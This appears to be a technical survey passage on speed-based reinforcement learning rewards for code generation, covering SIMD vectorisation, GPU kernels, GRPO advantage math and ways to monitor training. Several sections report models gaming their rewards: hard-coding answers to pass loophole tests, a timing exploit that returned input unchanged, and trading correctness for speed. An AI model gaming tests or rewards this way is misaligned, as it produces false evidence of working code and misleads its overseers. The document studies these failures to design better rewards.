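Equal rewards for wrong and slow programs do not always damage a policy. The gated binary reward of Chambon and colleagues gives −1 both to wrong programs and to correct ones that miss the speed target, yet pass@1 still ended at 46–47%. One likely reason is that this reward, unlike NSR, has a ceiling. A program that just meets the target earns as much as one that is ten times faster, so a policy that can already meet the target gains nothing by taking more risks.

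The strictness of the time limit also affects correctness. In another set of runs, Chambon and colleagues set the limit for each test to the time of the slowest solution in a chosen group of human solutions. Pass@1 ended at 45.0% when that group was the fastest 80% of solutions and at 39.2% when it was the fastest 20%. Under stricter limits, more correct programs receive the same −1 reward as wrong ones, so training favors correct programs less strongly.

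Before training starts, an engineer can check which reward a run actually uses by scoring three programs: one that does not compile, one that quickly returns a wrong answer, and one that is correct but slower than the baseline.

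## The vectorisation experiment that recorded a rise and a fall

Li and colleagues wanted a small model that writes good SIMD code. They ran NSR, their speed-only reward, only as a side comparison to justify the combined reward they had designed.

### Writing SIMD code by hand

A SIMD instruction performs the same operation on several numbers at once. Processors with AVX have registers 256 bits wide, which hold eight single-precision numbers or four double-precision ones. SSE, an older Intel instruction set, mainly uses 128-bit registers, which hold half as many. Programmers can reach these instructions from C or C++ through intrinsics, functions built into the compiler. Intel (2023) provides one for each AVX instruction that computes or moves data, and the name describes the operation. For example, `_mm256_add_ps` works on 256 bits, adds, and expects packed single-precision numbers. This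 code uses it to add two arrays, `a` and `b`, of length `n`:

```c
size_t i = 0;
for (; i + 8 <= n; i += 8) {
    __m256 x = _mm256_loadu_ps(a + i);             // eight numbers from a
    __m256 y = _mm256_loadu_ps(b + i);             // eight numbers from b
    _mm256_storeu_ps(c + i, _mm256_add_ps(x, y));  // eight sums into c
}
for (; i < n; i++) c[i] = a[i] + b[i];             // leftovers, one at a time
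```

If `n` is 20, the main loop handles 16 numbers and the last line handles the other four. Without the last line, the program would run slightly faster but leave out those four sums. A test that used only lengths divisible by eight would not catch the mistake.

A compiler can usually vectorise a loop this simple, so a model gains little by doing it explicitly. The model can gain more on code where the compiler cannot find a safe and worthwhile way to use SIMD. One example in the AutoVecCoder paper compares two arrays of small integers and returns 1 where both numbers are positive, −1 where both are negative, and 0 otherwise. The original code runs a chain of "if" statements for each pair, while the trained model's version handles 32 pairs at once without branching. It compares all the numbers with zero to produce masks, with ones where the condition holds and zeros elsewhere. It then combines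 the masks with the constants 1 and −1 to get all 32 answers.

This kind of code is hard for language models. In *SimdBench*, He, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on the same tasks with and without intrinsics, and all of them did worse with intrinsics. GPT-4o's pass@1 was 81.9% for ordinary C++ and 34.7% for code with AVX intrinsics. For SSE and AVX, the main problem was code that compiled but had faulty logic.

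### Training data and benchmark

Li and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For fine-tuning examples, they collected ordinary C and C++ functions, some from templates and some from existing programming datasets. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, translated each function into SIMD code, using a prompt that included the five most relevant entries from Intel's documentation. The team kept a translation only if it compiled, matched the original's outputs and was not too long, which left 7,685 examples.

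Li and colleagues used 3,988 functions for reinforcement learning, including some that DeepSeek-R1 had failed to translate. Each update used a batch of 64, and the full run made 280 updates over five epochs, or passes through the training set, which is about 56 updates per epoch. The harness ran each timing on its own processor core to limit interference. They do not report the number of rollouts per prompt or the strength of the KL penalty, both of which affect how quickly a policy can change.

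Li and colleagues measured progress on SimdBench, a set of 136 tasks by He and colleagues. Of these, 62 are original tasks built around basic operations such as comparisons and data movement, and 74 are adapted from HumanEval, a general programming benchmark. The correctness test compares each program with an ordinary C++ solution, first on special cases and then on random inputs. A program that contains no intrinsics fails. SimdBench normally gives the model a description in words, but Li and colleagues also gave it the ordinary function to translate. They scored each model separately on SSE and AVX, using the same tasks for both.

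### The combined reward

The reward that Li and colleagues designed, called VecRL, starts from the relative time saved:

$$\Delta = \frac{T_{\text{scalar}} - T_{\text{vector}}}{T_{\text{scalar}}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\text{speedup}}$$

Here $T_{\text{scalar}}$ is the running time of the original function and $T_{\text{vector}}$ that of the rewrite. The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The reward is then

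$$R = \mathbb{I}(\text{correct}) \cdot \bigl(2 + \tanh(3\Delta)\bigr)$$

The first factor is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The function tanh rises steeply around zero and flattens towards 1 and −1, so the reward for a correct program lies between 1 and 3.

| Program | Time saved (Δ) | Combined reward | NSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | – | 0 | 0 or 1, not stated |
| Correct, speedup 0.5 | −1 | 1.00 | 1 |
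| Correct, speedup 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Correct, speedup 1.25 | 0.2 | 2.54 | 1.25 |
| Correct, speedup 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.95 | 2.5 |
| Correct, speedup 10 | 0.9 | 2.99 | 10 |

Li and colleagues limited the speed term because a small change to SIMD code can make it ten times faster, and a few such programs could otherwise dominate the updates. Raising the speedup from 2.5 to 10 adds 7.5 to the NSR but only 0.04 to the combined reward, so most of the reward for speed comes from the first modest improvement over the compiler.

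The formula also makes risky code much less attractive. In the earlier example, aggressive rewrites earn more on average than cautious ones only if they pass more than about 83% of the time, compared with 24% or 5% under NSR.

### What happened in the first epoch

Li and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model for one epoch with each reward, then continued with the combined reward for the full five epochs. The numbers in brackets are the one-epoch percentages converted into tasks out of 136.

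| Training | AVX pass@1 | AVX fast_1 | SSE pass@1 | SSE fast_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 62.79% | 35.59% | 62.94% | 43.53% |
| NSR, one epoch | 63.97% (87) | 36.03% (49) | 70.59% (96) | 46.32% (63) |
| Combined, one epoch | 69.85% (95) | 41.18% (56) | 72.06% (98) | 47.79% (65) |
| Combined, five epochs | 76.76% | 47.35% | 77.35% | 53.53% |

The paper also plots both runs during the first epoch. The NSR run surged in both pass@1 and fast_1 around step 10, after roughly 640 prompts, then declined as training continued. Li and colleagues do not give the peak values in their text.

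They attribute the surge to the cold-start exploitation described earlier. In their account, the "high-risk vectorized patterns" that the policy had adopted were not robust, and as training continued, its programs became more fragile and specialised and no longer worked across different kinds of function.

Scores fell from their peak, but the run still finished above its starting point on all four measures. On AVX the model lost almost all of its gain, keeping less than two tasks' worth, but on SSE it still solved about ten more tasks than at the start. Someone who tested the model only before and after the epoch would have concluded that speed-only training had helped a little. The stricter definition of reward hacking given earlier requires the policy to end up worse than it began, so this run does not qualify if SimdBench scores stand for the true reward.

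NSR does not seem to have made correct programs more likely to beat the baseline. The share of correct programs that ran faster than the original function went from 57% before reinforcement learning to 56% after the NSR epoch on AVX, and from 69% to 66% on SSE. The small rise in fast_1 therefore came from having more correct programs. Most of the additional correct programs on SSE were no faster than the baseline. This fits a reward of 0 for wrong programs slightly better than a reward of 1, but the numbers are too small to settle the question.

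### The full run with the combined reward

The five-epoch run had no comparable fall. Li and colleagues tested it every 20 steps and described two phases. During the first two epochs, pass@1 rose from about 60% to 70% while fast_1 fluctuated without a clear trend. From the third epoch, pass@1 rose more slowly and fast_1 began to grow steadily.

The comparison with NSR stops after the first epoch, before the combined reward had produced its steady growth in speed. Without a longer NSR run, we cannot know whether NSR would have continued to decline, levelled off or recovered. The difference between 76.76% and 63.97% on AVX is also not a fair measure of the two rewards, because the model with the higher score had five times as much training.

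The finished model had the highest pass@1 and fast_1 of the models Li and colleagues tested. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the finished model's training examples, scored 73.5% on AVX and 69.9% on SSE. GPT-5 scored 62.5% on AVX and 55.9% on SSE.

Much of the improvement in fast_1 again came from gains in correctness. On SSE, the share of correct programs that beat the baseline was 69% both before reinforcement learning and after all five epochs. On AVX, that share rose from 57% to 62%, so the model also seems to have become somewhat better at writing fast code there.

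Li and colleagues describe the median speedups, 0.99 on AVX and 1.02 on SSE, as medians over correct programs only. But if 62% of the correct AVX programs were faster than the baseline, the median correct program must have a speedup above 1. The figures make sense if the median covers all programs and ranks wrong ones below every correct one. That median rises when more programs pass, even if none of them gets faster. The same applies to the 75th percentile, which rose from 1.85 to 2.74 on AVX.

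### How much could be chance

Every one-epoch score in the table is a multiple of 1/136, which suggests Li and colleagues tested one program per task. The scores before training and after five epochs are multiples of 1/680, as they would be with five programs per task. Li and colleagues say the scores before training are averages of five runs.

With one program per task, the combined reward's lead over NSR in pass@1 is eight tasks on AVX and two on SSE. The usual formula for the standard error of a pass rate $p$ on $N$ tasks, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give before discussing its weaknesses, is

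$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

A pass rate of 70% on 136 tasks has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two models is usually larger, but testing both on the same tasks reduces it, because both tend to fail on the hard ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference is typically about the same as that of a single score.

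By this rule, a gap needs to be about 8 points, or 11 tasks, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The AVX gap is 5.9 points and the SSE gap is 1.5. This threshold may be slightly too low. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

The combined reward does better in all four comparisons, but these are not independent evidence, because SSE and AVX use the same tasks and fast_1 counts only programs that also count towards pass@1.

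The rise and fall in the plot could also be partly noise. The fine-tuned model solved 62.8% of the AVX tasks with one program but 91.9% with five tries, so on many tasks it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, these two figures imply that an unchanged model's score would vary between single-program tests with a standard deviation of about 3 points. A brief rise of a few points would therefore not be unusual, but several high scores in a row followed by several low ones would be much harder to explain by chance. Even then, as Wang points out, a training curve repeats the same questions, so it cannot show how much the result depends on that set of questions.

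Variation between training runs is another source of error, and Li and colleagues report one result for each reward and no repeated runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many runs per method it takes to establish an improvement, based on the variation between runs in its experiments. A 5-point improvement needs 16 runs and a 2-point one needs 99, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. At that level of variation, the AVX gap would need about 12 runs with each reward and the SSE gap about 180. Chambon and colleagues saw much less variation in their experiments, with chance differences of up to about 2 points. If the same were true here, training variation could easily explain the SSE gap but not the AVX gap.

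This problem also occurs in practice. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies the faithfulness of models' reasoning rather than fast code, compared two rewards, with three training runs for each. Results varied more between runs than between rewards. With one reward, the measured effect was positive in two runs and negative in the third.

### The missing evidence for the explanation

Even if the surge and decline were real, the explanation based on risky patterns would still be a hypothesis, because Li and colleagues show no programs from the NSR run. Their case studies of optimised code all illustrate the model trained with the combined reward. They do not count the risky patterns at the start, peak or end of the epoch, or report how often programs that used them failed.

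There is also no curve of the NSR itself. If the reward on the training tasks kept rising while SimdBench scores fell, the policy was getting better at something that did not carry over to other tasks. If both fell, unstable updates would be a more natural explanation.

Results for individual tasks would help too, because the total can stay similar while the set of solved tasks changes a lot. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, averaged the weights of two code models in different proportions, one trained with stricter efficiency tests than the other. The share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat over a wide range of proportions, yet 47% of the problems were solvable with some proportions and not with others. The NSR model solved 87 AVX tasks correctly, compared with an average of about 85 before training, and these could be mostly the same tasks or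 a substantially different set. If the policy had narrowed to a few patterns, it should have started solving tasks that suit those patterns and stopped solving others.

The comparison also changes several parts of the reward at once. The combined reward may treat wrong programs differently, and it also limits the credit for large speedups and distinguishes slightly slow correct programs from very slow ones. Any of these could account for the difference. For example, a run that kept the correctness gate and base reward of 2 but removed the tanh limit would show how much the limit contributes.

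Li and colleagues use the word "exploitation" for the NSR run and discuss reward hacking only in connection with programs that make shallow use of SIMD. Some tasks, such as reordering the rows of a matrix, involve no arithmetic, so wide loads and stores are all the vectorisation they need. In fewer cases, the model loaded data with SIMD instructions and then did the calculations one number at a time. The team does not count this partial vectorisation as reward hacking, because the programs use intrinsics legitimately and run faster. However, it falls short of the parallel computation that SIMD offers. The combined reward depends only on correctness and running time, so it does not discourage partial vectorisation. Li and colleagues suggest that future rewards could also measure how much of the computation is parallel.

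## Why a speed reward can help first and harm later

Li and colleagues attribute the decline of their speed-only run to risky patterns that training amplified, but they did not measure those patterns. Some of their explanation follows from the math. The GRPO formula determines how one very fast program affects the rest of its group, and simple algebra gives the pass rate at which a risky trick raises the expected reward. Other experiments have measured parts of the explanation. The least certain part is the order of events, with correctness rising first and falling later.

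### A few very large speedups

The distribution of speedups is heavy-tailed, meaning most are small and a few are very large. Across the 250 KernelBench tasks, *CUDA-L1* reports a median speedup of 1.42, a mean of 3.12 and a maximum of 120. The program with the maximum speedup contributes about 15% of the mean.

Some of the large speedups are genuine. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. The reference code performs a full matrix multiplication, although most of the diagonal matrix is zeros. The trained model's code multiplies each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry and runs 64 times as fast.

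Small edits can also have large effects. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to speed up C++ competition programs. One of its rewrites ran 27 times as fast as the original while using the same algorithm to compare two strings. The rewrite read the input with plain C functions and dropped a line that cleared a 4-megabyte table of zeros. The team timed programs on a simulated processor that gives the same result on every run, so the speedup was not due to noise.

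Such a program can give other correct programs a negative advantage in a GRPO update. For example, suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four are wrong, three are correct with a speedup of 1.1, and one is correct with a speedup of 20. Under the gated speedup reward, the mean is 2.91 and the standard deviation is 6.48, so each of the three correct programs with a speedup of 1.1 has an advantage of (1.1 − 2.91) / 6.48 = −0.28. The table compares this reward with the two from the AutoVecCoder experiment.

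| Programs | Gated speedup | Floored speedup, wrong earns 1 | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four wrong | −0.45 | −0.38 | −0.98 |
| Three correct, speedup 1.1 | −0.28 | −0.37 | +0.84 |
| One correct, speedup 20 | +2.64 | +2.65 | +1.42 |

Both speed-only rewards make ordinary correct code less likely after the update and give it nearly the same advantage as broken code. If the eighth program had been another ordinary correct one, correct programs would have had an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, a gap of 2. The fast program reduces that gap to 0.17 under the gated reward.

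In this group, an outlier speedup above 5.5, well below 20, is enough to give the ordinary correct programs a negative advantage under the gated reward. If wrong programs earn 1, the threshold falls to 1.5. Under the combined reward, no outlier speedup can make the ordinary correct programs' advantage negative.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation does limit the outlier's own advantage. In a group of $G$ rollouts, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for eight rollouts and 3.87 for sixteen. Without the division, the program with a speedup of 20 would have an advantage of 17, and a program with a speedup of 200 would have an advantage of 175. Chambon and colleagues skip the division, which is safe because their rewards never exceed 1, but it would be risky with raw speedup.

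An experiment with GPU kernels suggests that rewarding raw speedup distorts training, though there it mainly hurt the kernels' speed. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that can compile, test and revise a kernel many times before it finishes. They compared two rewards, both of which gave −1 for a wrong kernel. For a correct kernel, one gave the speedup over code from PyTorch's compiler. The other gave 1, rising to 2 if the kernel took over 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch and to 3 if it also beat the compiler's code by that margin.

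When the reward was raw speedup, the model beat the compiler on 60.4% of tasks, compared with 96.8% under the four-level reward. Pass rates were 96.8% and 98.8%, respectively. Dai and colleagues attribute the weaker result to outliers and a bias towards easy kernels, where large speedups are available. They trained with PPO, which does not rescale rewards task by task as GRPO does, so easy kernels could also have outweighed hard ones in training.

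Other kernel projects cap the speed reward for similar reasons. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) uses the logarithm of the speedup, with the speedup capped at 16. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) caps the speedup at 4, but found that the exact cap made little difference because typical speedups during training stayed well below it. Outliers are therefore a smaller problem on some tasks than on others.

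### When risky code pays

Outliers matter most when the code that produces them often fails. Suppose a policy can write a safe program, which always passes and earns $R_{\text{safe}}$, or a risky one, which passes with probability $p$. The risky program earns $R_{\text{fast}}$ if it passes and $R_{\text{wrong}}$ if it fails. It has the higher average reward when

$$p\,R_{\text{fast}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{wrong}} > R_{\text{safe}}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{R_{\text{safe}} - R_{\text{wrong}}}{R_{\text{fast}} - R_{\text{wrong}}}$$

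The earlier thresholds for cautious and aggressive rewrites are cases of this formula. The next table applies it to several rewards, with a safe speedup of 1.1 and a risky speedup of 6. *AMDKernelVault* gives 0.4 for code that compiles, another 1 if it is correct, and up to 1.5 more for speed. Its row assumes the failed programs still compile.

| Reward | Wrong | Safe, speedup 1.1 | Risky, speedup 6 | Risk pays above |
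|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floored speedup, wrong earns 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 6 | 2% |
| Gated speedup | 0 | 1.1 | 6 | 18% |
| Speedup, wrong earns −1 (Dai and colleagues) | −1 | 1.1 | 6 | 30% |
| *AMDKernelVault* | 0.4 | 1.41 | 2.9 | 40% |
| Combined reward (Li and colleagues) | 0 | 2.27 | 2.99 | 76% |
| Four levels (Dai and colleagues) | −1 | 3 | 3 | never |

A correctness gate alone does not stop a policy from trading correctness for speed. Under the gated speedup, the threshold falls as the possible speedup grows, to below 2% at a speedup of 60. Under the combined reward, it stays at about 76% however fast the risky program is.

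A limit on the speed reward is not enough by itself either. *AMDKernelVault* has such a limit, but its threshold is much lower than the combined reward's because less of the total reward depends on correctness. Under the four-level reward, a program 10% faster than both baselines earns the maximum, so taking a risk for more speed earns no extra reward.

An experiment by Ramasubramanian and colleagues illustrates this trade-off. Their reward was the gated speedup, and the prompt contained a working program, so copying it always earned a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's programs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster than the original, and 2.1% were correct and faster. If all the wrong programs were attempts at a real rewrite and all the correct but no faster ones were copies, about 2.7% of rewrites succeeded. Those successful rewrites would have needed to run about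 36 times as fast as the original, on average, for rewriting to earn as much as copying.

With GRPO, the model learned to copy. More than 98% of its programs passed the tests, and the average reward settled just below 1. Training the same model with the same reward but a different advantage formula, which gives more weight to rare, high-reward programs, raised the average reward to 2.92. Fewer programs passed than with GRPO, even though the gate was strict and the timing was exact. Each result comes from three training runs.

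The GRPO runs also show that a few outliers do not always take over quickly. The outliers in these runs were probably too rare. If 2.1% of programs are correct and faster, at most about 29% of groups of sixteen contain one. Copies turn up much more often, and in a group with four copies and twelve failures, each copy has an advantage of +1.73. Many such updates can outweigh an occasional larger one. In the AutoVecCoder experiment, by contrast, more than a third of the programs already beat the baseline before reinforcement learning.

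### From early gains to later losses

The gated speedup can produce a rise and then a fall in correctness without any change in the reward. A toy model with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a policy has three styles of code and uses the same mix on every task. "Broken" code always fails and earns 0. "Careful" code always passes and earns 1.1. "Risky" code passes 40% of the time with a speedup of 6, so it earns 2.4 on average. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, the share of each style after an amount of training $t$ is

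$$\text{share}_k(t) \propto \text{share}_k(0)\, e^{R_k t}$$

where $R_k$ is the average reward of style $k$.

| Training $t$ | Broken | Careful | Risky | Programs that pass | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 55% | 5% | 57% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 15% | 63% | 21% | 72% | 1.21 |
| 2 | 3% | 43% | 53% | 65% | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0% | 18% | 81% | 51% | 2.15 |
| 4 | 0% | 6% | 94% | 43% | 2.32 |

At first, training mainly removes broken code. If only working programs can be rewarded for speed, training on a speed reward also improves correctness. Once little broken code is left, training favors risky code over careful code because risky code receives a higher reward. The pass rate then falls below its starting point while the average reward continues to rise.

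Under the combined reward, careful code earns 2.27 and risky code 1.19, so careful code takes over and the pass rate approaches 100%. If wrong programs earn 1, broken code earns almost as much as careful code. The pass rate then stays at about 57% briefly and falls without first rising. Li and colleagues saw an early surge in correctness, so their run looks more like the version in which wrong programs earn 0.

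The model leaves out the fact that a real policy reads the task before it chooses a style. If a trick works on 40% of tasks and the policy learns to recognise them, it can use the trick there and careful code elsewhere, and correctness need not fall. The trick lowers correctness only if the policy also uses it on tasks where it doesn't work. In SIMD code, for example, a policy might stop writing the loop for leftover elements after training on many arrays whose length is a multiple of eight. Whether anything like this happened in the AutoVecCoder run is conjecture.

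The same decline may also occur if a trick passes the tests on the training tasks but fails on the benchmark's tasks or inputs. Correctness would then drop on the benchmark but not during training.

### Does the policy narrow?

Li and colleagues describe the later programs as "over-specialized", which implies that the policy had narrowed to a few patterns. Entropy, a common measure of such narrowing, falls as the policy concentrates its probability on fewer programs.

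Training on speed can narrow a policy without reducing its correctness. In the GRPO runs of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, entropy fell by a factor of ten to a hundred, while the pass rate rose above 98%. The policy had narrowed to copying, which preserves correctness but doesn't improve speed. In an older example from *Learning to Superoptimize Real-world Programs*, a model trained with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method, improved only the same five or six validation programs early and late in training.

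Drawing several programs per task is another way to check whether a policy has narrowed, because a narrowed policy produces similar programs and gains little from extra attempts. Chambon and colleagues trained one model to write correct programs that rank among the fastest 30% of human solutions. It solved 46.2% of problems with one attempt and 67.8% with ten. A model trained on the same tests for correctness alone solved 46.9% and 67.6%, so this speed reward caused no visible narrowing.

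The full AutoVecCoder run with the combined reward shows no sign of it either. The share of tasks solved within five attempts rose from 91.9% to 93.4% on AVX and from 87.5% to 94.9% on SSE. Li and colleagues do not report this figure for the speed-only run, though it would have directly tested their explanation.

Unstable updates could also cause an early peak followed by a decline. The first training attempt by Dai and colleagues collapsed after 17 steps. They trace the collapse to tokens to which the model assigned extremely low probabilities. Such tokens are common in GPU code because the model's training data contained so little of it. The software that generated the programs and the software that trained the model calculated probabilities with different numerical precision. For very unlikely tokens, these small differences caused large swings in the probability ratio that scales each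 update.

When the team skipped the fine-tuning stage on successful examples, the reward collapsed again and entropy rose sharply as the output became incoherent, whereas narrowing would have lowered entropy. The speed-only AutoVecCoder run also peaked early, around step 10, but this kind of collapse is less likely there because the run started from a fine-tuned model.

### Older research on imperfect rewards

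In a familiar pattern, performance on the true goal improves and then deteriorates as training pushes a stand-in reward higher. Zheng and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2022) and Gao and colleagues (2023) for the general problem that a reward may capture only part of the intended behaviour. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric explanation. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides, and each reward has a direction in which it increases fastest. Moving in the stand-in's direction may at first improve the true reward too. But when the policy reaches a side, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

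In the three-style model, the possible policies form a triangle with one style at each corner. The policy starts inside and moves away from the "broken" corner, so correctness improves. Once it reaches the side with no broken code, it can raise the speed reward only by shifting from careful towards risky code. In real problems, the shape has many more sides, and the policy could turn towards less correct code at each one. According to the paper, a decline in correctness should therefore become more likely as optimisation continues.

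A later theoretical paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), concludes that a KL penalty does not reliably protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward, because a policy can gain a huge reward by changing very little. For example, the ReLU kernel described earlier returned its input unchanged and measured 374 times as fast as the baseline. If training raised the probability of such a program from 0.01% to 1%, with raw speedup as the reward, the average reward would rise by about 3.7. The KL divergence would be about 0.036, so at *DeepSeekMath*'s penalty strength of 0.04, the penalty would be only 0.0014. The theory shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds them depends on the details of the run. Capping the reward prevents this problem.

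The analogy is close for timing exploits and for wrong code that passes the tests, because their high rewards are errors. It is weaker for the risky code in the break-even calculation. The 64-fold speedup from multiplying rows is real, and a program that fails half the time rightly gets no reward when it fails. The reward is accurate for each program there, but it gives reliability less weight than the engineer would.

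### Testing the explanation

If this account is right, a speed reward should do less harm when possible speedups are small, when tasks are so similar that one pattern suits them all, and when tests are strong enough to catch fragile code.

The assembly experiment of Wei and colleagues meets all three conditions. Training with the gated speedup as the reward raised the share of programs that passed from 61.4% to 95.0% with PPO and to 94.7% with GRPO. The PPO model's median speedup was 1.35 and its 75th percentile was 1.64. This range is so narrow that a trick that reaches 1.64 must pass more than 82% of the time to beat a safe program at 1.35, so the raw speedup behaves much like the combined reward. The programs all came from the same collection of competition solutions, and the tests covered an average of 96.2% of the lines in the evaluation programs.

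The model could also fall back on the compiler's working assembly code, which was included in its prompt. Without that code, the trained model produced no programs that compiled. Because these favourable conditions occurred together, the experiment cannot show which of them protected correctness.

The results of Dai and colleagues fit this explanation less well. GPU kernels allow very large speedups, yet the pass rate with raw speedup as the reward was only 2 points lower than with the four levels, possibly because the model could test and repair its code before finishing. A trick that fails 70% of the time on the first attempt may rarely fail after many revisions, so using it would reduce correctness much less.

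Chambon and colleagues found the opposite of what the account predicts about tests. They rewarded short running times on both the original, weak tests and their stronger, longer ones. The table compares two versions of this reward, which convert seconds into points differently, with training for correctness alone.

| Tests used in training | Correctness only | Running time, linear | Running time, logarithmic |
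|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.5% | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Stronger and longer | 46.9% | 43.1% | 42.5% |

With the original tests, pass@1 changed by less than 2 points, which chance could explain, but with the stronger tests it fell by about 4 points. Differences in running time on the original tests were mostly noise, so they did not push the policy in a consistent direction. The stronger tests measured real differences in speed, which created pressure to give up correctness. This reward has an upper limit, so outliers cannot have caused the drop.

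Zheng and colleagues found a similar tradeoff between speed and correctness without any reward for speedup. They rewarded models for passing every test up to a chosen input size, so a higher limit required a more efficient algorithm. Models trained with higher limits wrote fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers or crashed, and the share of hard problems solved hardly changed. Between 16% and 40% of the programs that had run out of time or memory passed every test when allowed 100 times as long, so training with higher limits had replaced some slow but correct programs with faster attempts that failed.

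The loss of correctness depended on how hard the problems were for each model. The 32-billion-parameter model traded correctness for speed only on hard problems, while the 7-billion-parameter model already did so on medium ones. A speed reward is therefore most likely to reduce correctness on tasks that the model can only just solve.

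## Reading the training curves

The training reward can keep rising while the policy loses correctness, so an engineer can't detect the loss from the reward curve alone. Detecting it requires testing the policy on tasks held out of training, at fixed steps from the start of the run. Saving every tested program with its results also helps, because rerunning old programs can settle many doubts about a curve without another training run.

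### What to log

| Measurement | Measured on | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Held-out tasks | Loss of correctness |
| fast_1 | Held-out tasks | Fewer useful programs, whether wrong or slow |
| Speedup of correct programs | Held-out tasks | Changes in speed itself |
| pass@10 | Held-out tasks | Tasks the policy can no longer solve at all |
| Failures by type | Held-out tasks | Incoherent code or risky code |
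| Distinct code patterns | Held-out tasks | Narrowing |
| Zero-advantage groups | Training tasks | Updates without information |
| Average reward | Training tasks | A gap between reward and quality |

Tests need to be frequent early in training. Li and colleagues tested their five-epoch run every 20 updates, so a surge around update 10, like the one in their speed-only run, would fall between the first two tests. Testing 20 programs for each of SimdBench's 136 tasks means running 2,720 programs, which is a lot to repeat every few updates. It takes less computation to save checkpoints (copies of the model) often, test each with a few programs, and retest with larger samples where the curve turns.

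For pass@k with $k$ above 1, the usual estimate comes from $n$ programs per task, of which $m$ are correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 4 of 20 programs for a task are correct, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@5 is 72%. Each pass@k score is then averaged over tasks. When pass@1 falls but pass@10 stays about the same, the policy can still solve the tasks, but less reliably. Chambon and colleagues saw this on LiveCodeBench, which contains programming problems outside their training data. A 32-billion-parameter model trained for speed and correctness scored 2.5 points lower on pass@1 than one trained for correctness alone, but only 0.7 points lower on pass@10.

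Failure types help distinguish between the explanations in the previous section. More compile errors suggest incoherent output, as in Dai and colleagues' collapsed run, while more wrong answers from programs that compile suggest risky code. Failure counts can also explain a gain. In Jing and colleagues' experiment, compile failures fell from 266 to 131 of the 306 test tasks, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement in correctness.

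Zero-advantage groups need two counts, one for groups in which every program fails and one for groups in which every program earns the same positive reward. A speed requirement can raise the first count and lower the second. For the 7-billion-parameter model of Chambon and colleagues, it raised the share of batches skipped for lack of any advantage from 25% to about 32%, because more groups failed entirely. For one 32-billion-parameter model, it lowered the share by about a tenth, because programs in all-correct groups now differed in speed.

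With a raw speedup reward, this count can miss narrowing because timing noise gives even identical programs slightly different rewards. In that case, a better warning sign is the share of groups whose rewards differ by no more than the timing noise.

Counting code patterns is harder to automate. For SIMD code, a simple method is to list the intrinsics each program calls and count the distinct lists. Chambon and colleagues used a language model to classify why one program in a pair was faster than the other. In 47% of the pairs that it could classify, the speed-trained model's program was faster because of its input and output. The language model identified the faster program only 68% of the time, so the team discarded pairs on which it was right fewer than three times in ten.

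Rare patterns are also worth tracking. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes in the tests. One loophole let a program pass by handling only the examples visible in the prompt. At first, most programs that passed this way were ordinary failed attempts. Programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated training.

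The average training reward belongs on its own axis because its scale depends on the reward formula. The important sign is a reward that keeps rising after held-out correctness stops rising. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, tracks the true reward during training. The true reward levelled off in two models when cheating began and fell in two others, so watching only for a fall would have missed half of these cases.

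### Splitting fast_1 into correctness and speed

Fast_1 can rise because more programs are correct or because more of the correct ones are fast. The two parts multiply:

$$\text{fast}_1 = c \times s$$

Here $c$ is the share of programs that are correct, and $s$ is the share of correct programs that beat the baseline. The change between two checkpoints splits exactly into two terms, where a bar means the average of the two checkpoints:

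$$\Delta\,\text{fast}_1 = \bar{s}\,\Delta c + \bar{c}\,\Delta s$$

The first term is the contribution of correctness, and the second is the contribution of speed. In the full AutoVecCoder run, $s$ stayed at 69.2% on SSE and rose from 56.7% to 61.7% on AVX. The table applies the split to the AutoVecCoder results and to two runs by Chambon and colleagues with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the rows for those two runs, "fast" means within the fastest half of human solutions, and the change is from step 1,000 to step 10,000.

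| Run | Change in fast programs | From correctness | From speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSR, one epoch, AVX | +0.4 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| NSR, one epoch, SSE | +2.8 | +5.2 | −2.4 |
| Combined, one epoch, AVX | +5.6 | +4.1 | +1.5 |
| Combined, one epoch, SSE | +4.3 | +6.2 | −1.9 |
| Combined, five epochs, AVX | +11.8 | +8.3 | +3.5 |
| Combined, five epochs, SSE | +10.0 | +10.0 | 0.0 |
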